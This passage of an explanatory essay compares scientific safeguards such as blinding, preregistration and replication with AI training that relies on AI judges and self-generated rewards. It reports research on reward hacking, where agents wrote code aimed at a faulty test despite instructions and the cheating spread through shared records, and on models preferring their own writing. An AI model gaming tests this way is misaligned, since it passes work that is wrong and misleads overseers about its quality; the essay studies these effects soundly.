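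The preference training improved the model little or not at all in mathematics, database code and following instructions, and sometimes made it worse. In mathematics, training did improve the model when the judge always picked the better answer, even though the model had started by imitating the same flawed examples.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict over how much training should change the model. If the penalty for changing is small, the model learns the judge's mistakes. A large penalty prevents this, but also stops the model from unlearning the mistakes it learned from the examples. Discarding the verdicts the judge was less sure of helped a little. In one mathematics test, accuracy after a round of training was 32% with all the comparisons and 36% with only the 15% the judge was most confident about.

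The same kind of unreliable comparison was more useful for correcting the examples. In Ye and colleagues' alternative method, the judge compares each example with a new answer from the model. If it prefers the new answer, that answer can replace the example, but at most 15% of the examples can change in a round. The researchers then train a fresh model on the corrected set. This method did better than preference training in all four of their settings. Performance fell when they replaced examples without consulting the judge, so its verdicts contained useful information despite being unreliable.

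Ye and colleagues say the examples will improve if the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. In the simple model of good and bad changes, that is enough only if at least half the proposed replacements are better than the originals. That condition may have held here, since models that imitated the flawed examples usually did better than the small model that wrote them.

People working in a hurry gave similar results. They had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. One person, asked to explain a "random forest", a machine learning method, described an unmapped forest. Someone else later chose a model's correct explanation over that one. Over two rounds, correcting the examples improved the model faster and more steadily than preference training did.

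### When many comparisons help

A model's own comparisons can guide its search for an answer very well. In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write several answers to a question, then compare them in pairs and choose the better of each pair. Their program turned all the verdicts so far into Bradley–Terry scores with margins of uncertainty, and directed further comparisons to answers that might still be the best. They then showed the model some of the leading answers with their scores, and it wrote new answers.

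Karlekar and colleagues report 94% accuracy on a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, 20 percentage points more than the best other method they tried. On programming problems their method reached 37%, over 12 points more than similar methods. The search itself used no correct answers or outside judge.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *OpenDeepThink*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and compared programs for 192 competition problems. The model started with 20 programs per problem and rewrote the better ones using the criticisms it had made while comparing them.

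| | All problems | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| One program, chosen at random | 61% | 11% |
| Winner among the first 20 | 72% | 23% |
| Winner after three rounds of rewriting | 83% | 50% |

In a separate test on 500 pairs, the model was also right more often when it compared the two answers (86%) than when it scored each one alone (59%).

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute* (2024) gives two conditions under which the failure probability of a knockout tournament of this kind falls toward zero as the model writes more answers and repeats more comparisons. The model must have some chance of writing a correct answer, and it must be right more than half the time when it compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. For example, if the model settles each match by a majority of 101 independent comparisons, each with a 60% chance of being right, a single correct answer among 32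 has about a 90% chance of winning all five rounds.

A judge that is right more than half the time on average can still be usually wrong about particular questions. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on three quarters of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Its single verdicts are right 67.5% of the time. If it repeats every comparison many times and follows the majority, its accuracy rises and levels off at 75%, because it becomes almost always right about the first group of questions and almost always wrong about the others.

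This explains much of the difference between the successes and the failures. A mathematics solution or a program often contains a specific mistake that a judge can find by comparing it with another attempt. A judge that misses the mistake once may find it the next time. A judge that mistakes political leaning for accuracy will probably do so in every comparison, so repetition makes its verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. The loops in Stroganov's experiment had neither a clear standard nor repeated tests.

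In *Duel-Evolve* and *OpenDeepThink*, the search produces an answer without changing the model, so a mistake on one question doesn't affect the next. Preference training updates the model using the judge's choices, so the judge's mistakes can carry over to other questions.

Zhou and colleagues also tried their method on 82 difficult questions from many fields, using the same model to write and judge. The method seemed to improve answers in fields where they are objectively right or wrong, and to make them worse in more subjective fields. The pattern is uncertain with so few questions, but it is what one would expect if the model's comparisons are less reliable in subjective fields.

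## Which scientific safeguards worked, and whether they carry over to training

Repeating a comparison can average out a judge's random mistakes, but not the ones the judge makes every time. Scientists have the same problem when colleagues share an assumption or an instrument. They have developed several safeguards that don't rely on any one judge being right, and most have a counterpart in AI training.

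### Checks that don't depend on the judge

An error can reinforce itself when judges' beliefs affect the evidence they use for their next verdict. Experiments can interrupt this, because people's beliefs don't change what the apparatus does. Predicting something new also protects against it, since nobody can adjust a theory to fit a result they haven't seen. For example, Newcomb could adjust the law of gravity to fit Mercury's orbit, but the moon's motion later ruled out his adjustment.

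Developers get similar protection by running a model's code, or by using a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks, but it can't check whether the model has proved the statement the user had in mind.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, found that a check can help even if it isn't applied to the answers. They used one 4-billion-parameter model as both a proposer, which wrote short Python programs, and a solver, which predicted their output with an initial accuracy of about 14%. In some runs, a filter ran each program twice and kept it for training only if it worked and gave the same output both times. The solver earned rewards either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers.

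| Solver's reward | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the true output | 71% | Under 1% |
| Agreeing with its own other answers | 67% | Under 1% |

Agreement rewards worked nearly as well as ground-truth rewards when the filter was on. Without the filter, even ground-truth rewards failed, because the proposer began to write programs whose output changed from run to run, leaving the solver no right answer to learn. Under agreement rewards, the solver collapsed much as models trained on their own votes had, giving consistent but wrong answers.

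Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small invented language where every valid program has exactly one output. In this language, true rewards caused no collapse without the filter, but agreement rewards still caused it. The model's own agreement caused the collapse in both languages, so unclear questions can't fully explain it.

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the filter rather than the reward, but this is too general. The mathematics problems in the DAPO set each had one right answer, so they would have passed a filter of this kind, yet models trained on their own votes on those problems still collapsed. The filter may help less with other kinds of question, or in training longer than the study's 700 steps. It is also an external check, since it has to run every program.

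Small leaks in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs barely changed. When it let through 40%, accuracy on test programs fell to 0.4%. Even then, the average score across several kinds of test was slightly higher than before training, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

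### Methods that err in different ways

Peirce valued agreement between different methods as evidence. Such agreement helped the French physicist Jean Perrin convince scientists that atoms exist. By 1913 he could list about a dozen methods that gave similar estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a mole.

In one of them, he counted tiny grains of resin at different heights in water. Gravity pulls the grains down, while collisions with water molecules keep knocking them about. If molecules are real, the number of grains should fall over a height h by the factor

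exp(−N·m·g·h / (R·T))

where N is Avogadro's number, m is the mass of a grain minus that of the water it displaces, g is the strength of gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. In one experiment the number of grains roughly halved with every 0.03 millimetres of height. Perrin had measured everything else in the formula, so he could solve it for N, and got about 7 × 10²³. These are some of the values in his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, in units of 10²³:

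| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Number of grains at different heights | 6.8 |
| Distance the grains wander | 6.9 |
| Rotation of the grains | 6.5 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Helium produced by radioactivity | 6.4 |

Measurements of helium from radium and of resin grains in water gave nearly the same number, and there would be no reason for them to agree if molecules did not exist. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a prominent sceptic, had accepted atoms by 1909. But the agreement was better evidence for atoms than for the exact number, which is 6.02. Every estimate in the table is too high, and the three that used grains are 8% to 14% too high.

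Developers who want independent verdicts often use a panel of AI judges from different companies. If there are n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This equals n if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 judges. The majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge, though independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. At this correlation, adding judges could never raise the panel's worth above about 2.6.

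Kohli's corresponding figure for people was 5.8. The comparison favors people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

More accurate judges can be less independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate judges will all be marked wrong when the listed answer is wrong.

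Mixing strong judges with weaker ones made their errors more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six strong ones, the panel's equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges above alone. On a second set of questions, where the strong judges were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71% to their 68%. Adding judges to gain independence therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

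*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) proposes looking for independence inside a single model. If a model's training text repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, the model would learn to say so. A person who kept hearing this could check it against encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers. Lopez-Paz thinks the truth is what stays the same across such sources (invariance), and that it can differ from what is most probable in any one of them.

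In the proposed procedure, the model first lists perspectives that might change its answer. For a set of symptoms, it might list those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The model answers from each perspective and then extracts what the answers have in common, or declines to answer if they share nothing. Developers could also train the model on the result. Because this method changes the prompt each time, unlike majority voting, it might catch answers that depend on how someone asked. Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with it. An earlier method for training simpler systems to rely on invariant patterns showed little clear advantage over ordinary training.

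### Hiding the result and fixing the plan

Experimenters in the 1930s probably stopped looking for faults when their results reached the accepted speed of light. Blinding keeps experimenters from knowing when that happens. With the apparatus that read 11 when the true value was 10 and the accepted value was 7, a colleague could secretly add a number to every reading. The experimenter then couldn't tell when the result reached 7 and would have no reason to stop there.

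Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, did something similar when they measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a frequency they kept secret until the analysis was finished. The result, announced in 2021, agreed with an earlier measurement from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The analysts couldn't have steered toward that value, so this agreement is much better evidence than the one in the 1930s.

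A 2012 review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues covered 21 medical trials in which the same patients were judged by assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received and by assessors who didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36%. A larger review in 2020 found no clear average difference between blinded and unblinded trials, but it compared different trials with one another, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

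Preregistration acts at an earlier stage, by having researchers publish their plan before they see the data. This stops them from searching 20 measures of health for one that happens to look good. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other research practices also changed around that time, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

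A plan is also of little use if nobody can compare it with what the researchers did. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes checks of 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. Checkers could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final datasets, but only 28% from the raw data. The difference came from steps such as excluding participants and constructing variables, the kinds of choices preregistration is meant to restrict.

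Some of the more successful training methods resemble these safeguards. Guo and colleagues hid a test from the models that had to pass it, and Shafayat and colleagues recorded a model's votes before training began and left them unchanged.

Sui and Hooi (2026) test blinding more directly in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*. They had four copies of a model answer a question, rank and criticise one another's answers, revise their own and rank again. The copies could not see one another's rankings. When Sui and Hooi removed this blinding, a measure of how well the copies ranked mathematics answers fell from 0.78 to 0.45, and their accuracy on the problems fell from 87.1% to 82.5%.

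Blinding protects only against the influence of what it hides. Removing the names from two answers, for example, leaves the writing style of each visible. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing better than chance and tend to prefer it.

### Repeating studies and publishing the failures

Even honest experiments can mislead people who see only some of the results. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that keeps testing a claim until it accepts the claim as fact or rejects it. In the model, readers update their beliefs correctly on each published result but don't allow for unpublished ones.

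In one of their examples, a test supports a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. A positive result should therefore triple the odds that the claim is true, and a negative one should halve them. The claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose it is false, and researchers test it 50 times. They will get about 10 positive results and 40 negative ones. If journals publish everything, readers will be almost certain that the claim is false. But if only one negative result in ten appears, readers see 10 positive results and 4 negative ones, and the odds become

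(1/9) × 3¹⁰ / 2⁴ ≈ 410

Readers are now more than 99% certain of a false claim, and more tests would make them even more certain. With these error rates, journals would have to publish about 40% of negative results for the evidence to move readers toward the truth on average.

The example is plausible. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but published only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative and another 5 as positive. In the model, the community can more easily distinguish true claims from false ones if negative results become easier to publish as a claim nears acceptance.

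Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for these papers, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The largest recent set of replications suggests that many published findings need correcting. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Low statistical power probably doesn't explain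 the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The replicators tried 13 definitions of success, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzes the same data and concludes that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle a claim. Methods that combined the two and corrected for bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases, but their estimates were much closer to the replication's effect size. Exaggerated claims therefore seem to be more common than completely false ones.

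In *Why Science is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis doubts that science reliably corrects such mistakes. He distinguishes replications that expose a false discovery from biased replications that confirm it, which he calls "perpetuated fallacy". If nobody attempts a replication, the false discovery goes unchallenged. Ioannidis suggests that perpetuated and unchallenged fallacies may make up most of the evidence in several fields, including many areas of psychology. The new replications make this plausible for some fields but don't establish it, and they covered only the social and behavioural sciences.

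Simine Vazire and Alex Holcombe ask for evidence that a field corrects itself, instead of assuming it does. In a 2022 paper they argue that peer review has been inadequate, and propose looking for visible signs of self-correction, such as open data and published criticism. Holcombe had earlier argued that competition for space in prestigious journals made publishing corrections unrewarding. In a talk abstract from the Fetzer Franklin Fund, Vazire says that a community that put correction first would give its critics everything they need to find its errors.

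*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collected statements from 13 psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. Its survey suggested that such doubts are common but rarely become public.

A training pipeline can have its own publication bias. Hossain and colleagues note that developers commonly keep a training example only if enough AI judges agree about it. If the judges share a mistake, they will agree about the examples it affects, and developers will keep those examples.

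More votes on the same questions are also a poor substitute for replication, which requires new questions. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 questions and had ten judges compare two sets of answers on each. In up to 28% of the samples, one set seemed significantly better if they counted every vote as separate evidence, but not if they counted each question once.

### Rewarding critics and keeping groups apart

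The sociologist Robert Merton thought science was reliable more because scientists check one another's work than because they are personally honest. In a 1942 essay he listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science, and said that scientists' work undergoes "rigorous policing" by other experts. In later work he stressed that scientists compete for credit. A rival can gain by exposing a mistake, and scientists who expect this have a reason to check their own work first. This argument depends on critics getting credit, which Holcombe doubts.

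The philosopher Helen Longino adds that critics must differ from the people they criticise. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she describes anthropologists who assumed that men's hunting had driven human evolution and interpreted early stone tools as hunting equipment. Others, who thought women's gathering had mattered more, interpreted similar tools as equipment for digging up and preparing plants. People who share an assumption may not notice that they are making it. Longino therefore asks that a community provide places for criticism, respond to it, share public standards and not exclude people because they lack power.

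Too much contact between scientists can remove the differences that make criticism useful. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in 2007 with scientists choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment seems better so far and shares the results with neighbours. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 51%. In a first trial on ten patients, the new treatment has about a 35% chance of curing fewer than five. If everyone sees a few such results, everyone may abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would show it is better. In Zollman's simulations, communities in which everyone saw all the results decided faster but were wrong more often than those in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results.

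Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that this advantage appears mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, the trials are small and the treatments are nearly equal. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some of the model's other assumptions and found that the effect of communication varied greatly with the conditions. Zollman's model gives a reason not to let one early result reach everyone at once, but it doesn't show that real scientists would do better with less communication.

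Sui and Hooi applied the idea of rewarding critics to training. A copy of the model earns a reward when an answer it criticised scores higher after revision. The scores are calculated from the copies' own rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 87.1% on the mathematics problems, compared with 83.5% without the reward for criticism and 78.8% when trained through a similar conversation with rewards only for agreeing with the majority.

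Sui and Hooi designed the method for tasks such as creative writing, but tested it on problems with right answers, where a critic can point to a specific mistake. A critic can also earn a reward for an improvement that never happened, because Bradley–Terry scores are relative, with no fixed zero point, and an answer's score can rise when the other answers get worse.

AI agents that read one another's work can also pass on bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass by writing code aimed at that test, though its instructions forbade this. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest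 work. The models' parameters did not change, so the cheating spread only through what the agents read.

Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Scientists usually learn from a published refutation that an idea doesn't work, but an agent that reads a rejected cheat still finds code that passes the test. Keeping a full record of failures can therefore do harm in training that it wouldn't do in science.

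Criticism worked better when it came early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it. After one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 copied it, and after two warnings only 2 did. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings. In networks made of close-knit groups, 26% of agents were cheating, compared with 34% in networks with random links. This difference is consistent with separate groups slowing the spread of errors, but with only 12 networks it could be chance.

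### When every judge is a copy of one model

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so they have learned the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by asking one model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers. For Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, nine copies are equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

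Independent methods are the first safeguard to fail, because a model that answers as a haematologist and then as an endocrinologist draws on the same training both times. Lopez-Paz accepts that different prompts can expose an answer that depends on wording but cannot expose an error that runs throughout a model's training text. The proposal needs other models, searches of outside sources or experiments to catch that kind of error.

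Separate training helps more than separate sampling. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same starting model with different random seeds, and the correlation between their errors was between 0.36 and 0.39. Yang and colleagues used a different test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Even so, adding the second judge to a varied panel helped only as much as adding 0.11 of an independent judge.

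Copies can still criticise one another's careless mistakes, because a copy that makes such a mistake once may not make it again. Sui and Hooi's copies corrected 82% of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems and made 3% of the right ones wrong. On harder competition problems, they corrected 41% and made 9% wrong. But copies can't supply the critic Longino asks for, who doesn't share the group's assumptions. If one copy detected a shared mistake, the training would discourage it from flagging it, because the training also rewards copies for ranking answers as the majority does.

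Keeping copies apart protects them from mistakes they would pick up from one another. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents who saw an accepted cheat on their first problem also cheated on their second when both problems came in the same conversation. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. Separation doesn't prevent mistakes that copies make on their own. Among agents told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work.

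External checks depend least on who the judges are, because a program prints the same output no matter how many copies of a model expect a different one. But copies are likely to find the same flaw in a check, and to miss the same flaw if they wrote the check. A different model might notice a flaw that they missed. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It could have warned a team that included it, but one warning would probably not have been enough once the cheat had been accepted.
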